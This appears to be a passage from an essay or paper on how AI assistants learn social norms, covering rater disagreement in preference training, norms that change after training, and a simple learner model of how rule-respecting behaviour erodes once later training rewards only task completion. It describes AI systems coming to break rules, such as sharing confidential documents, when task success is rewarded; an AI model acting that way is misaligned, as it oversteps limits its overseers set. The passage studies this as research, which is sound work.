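Even trained raters disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Suppose 60 per cent of raters come from offices where interrupting people is friendly and 40 per cent from offices where it is rude. If the assistant starts out equally likely to interrupt or not, training with γ = 10 makes it interrupt about 98 per cent of the time, which almost eliminates the minority's norm even though nobody decided to do so.

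A reward model could avoid this if the prompts showed which kind of office each rater had in mind. When norms are tacit, the prompts usually wouldn't show this, because people don't think to mention such norms. Some developers replace many of the human judgements with those of a model guided by written principles, but then the people who write the principles decide instead of the raters.

Norms also change after training ends. Ines's office might install quiet booths, so that wearing headphones at a desk comes to mean only that someone wants to listen to music. A model with fixed weights would still avoid interrupting people wearing headphones until someone told it about the change or its developers retrained it. Retraining it on the old ratings would teach it the old norm again.

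### Does socialised behaviour last?

Developers may also undo what a model has learned by training it further on something else. Brennan and colleagues study this with a simple learner that chooses between completing a task and respecting a rule. After n experiences of a situation, k of which rewarded completing the task, it completes the task with probability

(1 + k) / (2 + n).

If people have rewarded respecting the rule in all 100 experiences so far, the learner breaks it about 1 per cent of the time. If it then moves to a test environment that rewards only completing the task, it breaks the rule with probability (1 + m)/(102 + m) after m experiences there. This probability reaches one half when m is 100.

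The last row of the table shows a learner that forgets. After each reward, it moves a tenth of the way towards whatever was rewarded.

| Memory | Experiences that rewarded the rule | Task-only experiences until it breaks the rule at least half the time | Task-only experiences until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
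| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgets | any number | at most 7 | at most 5 |

With a hundred times as much socialisation, a complete reversal takes a hundred times as long, but the first violation takes less than ten times as long. Developers also run many copies of a model at once. With 100 copies of the learner in the second row, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one breaks the rule at the first opportunity.

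A learner with a long memory adapts slowly when the norm changes. If the office really drops its headphones norm, the learner that counts everything needs another 100 experiences before it interrupts people even half the time, while the forgetful one needs at most seven. Neither learner can tell an office that has dropped the norm from a test environment that never had it, because in both cases it sees only that the rewards have changed.

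Brennan and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks that learned to predict which act would be rewarded. A network that kept retraining on its whole history broke the rule 12 per cent of the time after about 21 task-only experiences of each situation. Networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four such experiences.

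Nobody has yet shown that language models behave like this. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived later reinforcement learning, but this later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it didn't test the effect of rewarding task success alone. Brennan and colleagues propose such a test on a language model whose weights anyone can download. People would first reward the model for respecting rules, and an automated scorer would then reward only completed tasks. The researchers would vary the length of each phase, reverse the order, and compare training with and without the earlier examples.

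The experimenters would also make the task increasingly valuable to see whether the model became more willing to break the rule. For a rule against sharing confidential documents, that would be a bad sign. But the headphones norm should give way when something is urgent enough, so the experiment should also include some rules like it. A model that followed those rules regardless of the stakes would also have failed to learn them.
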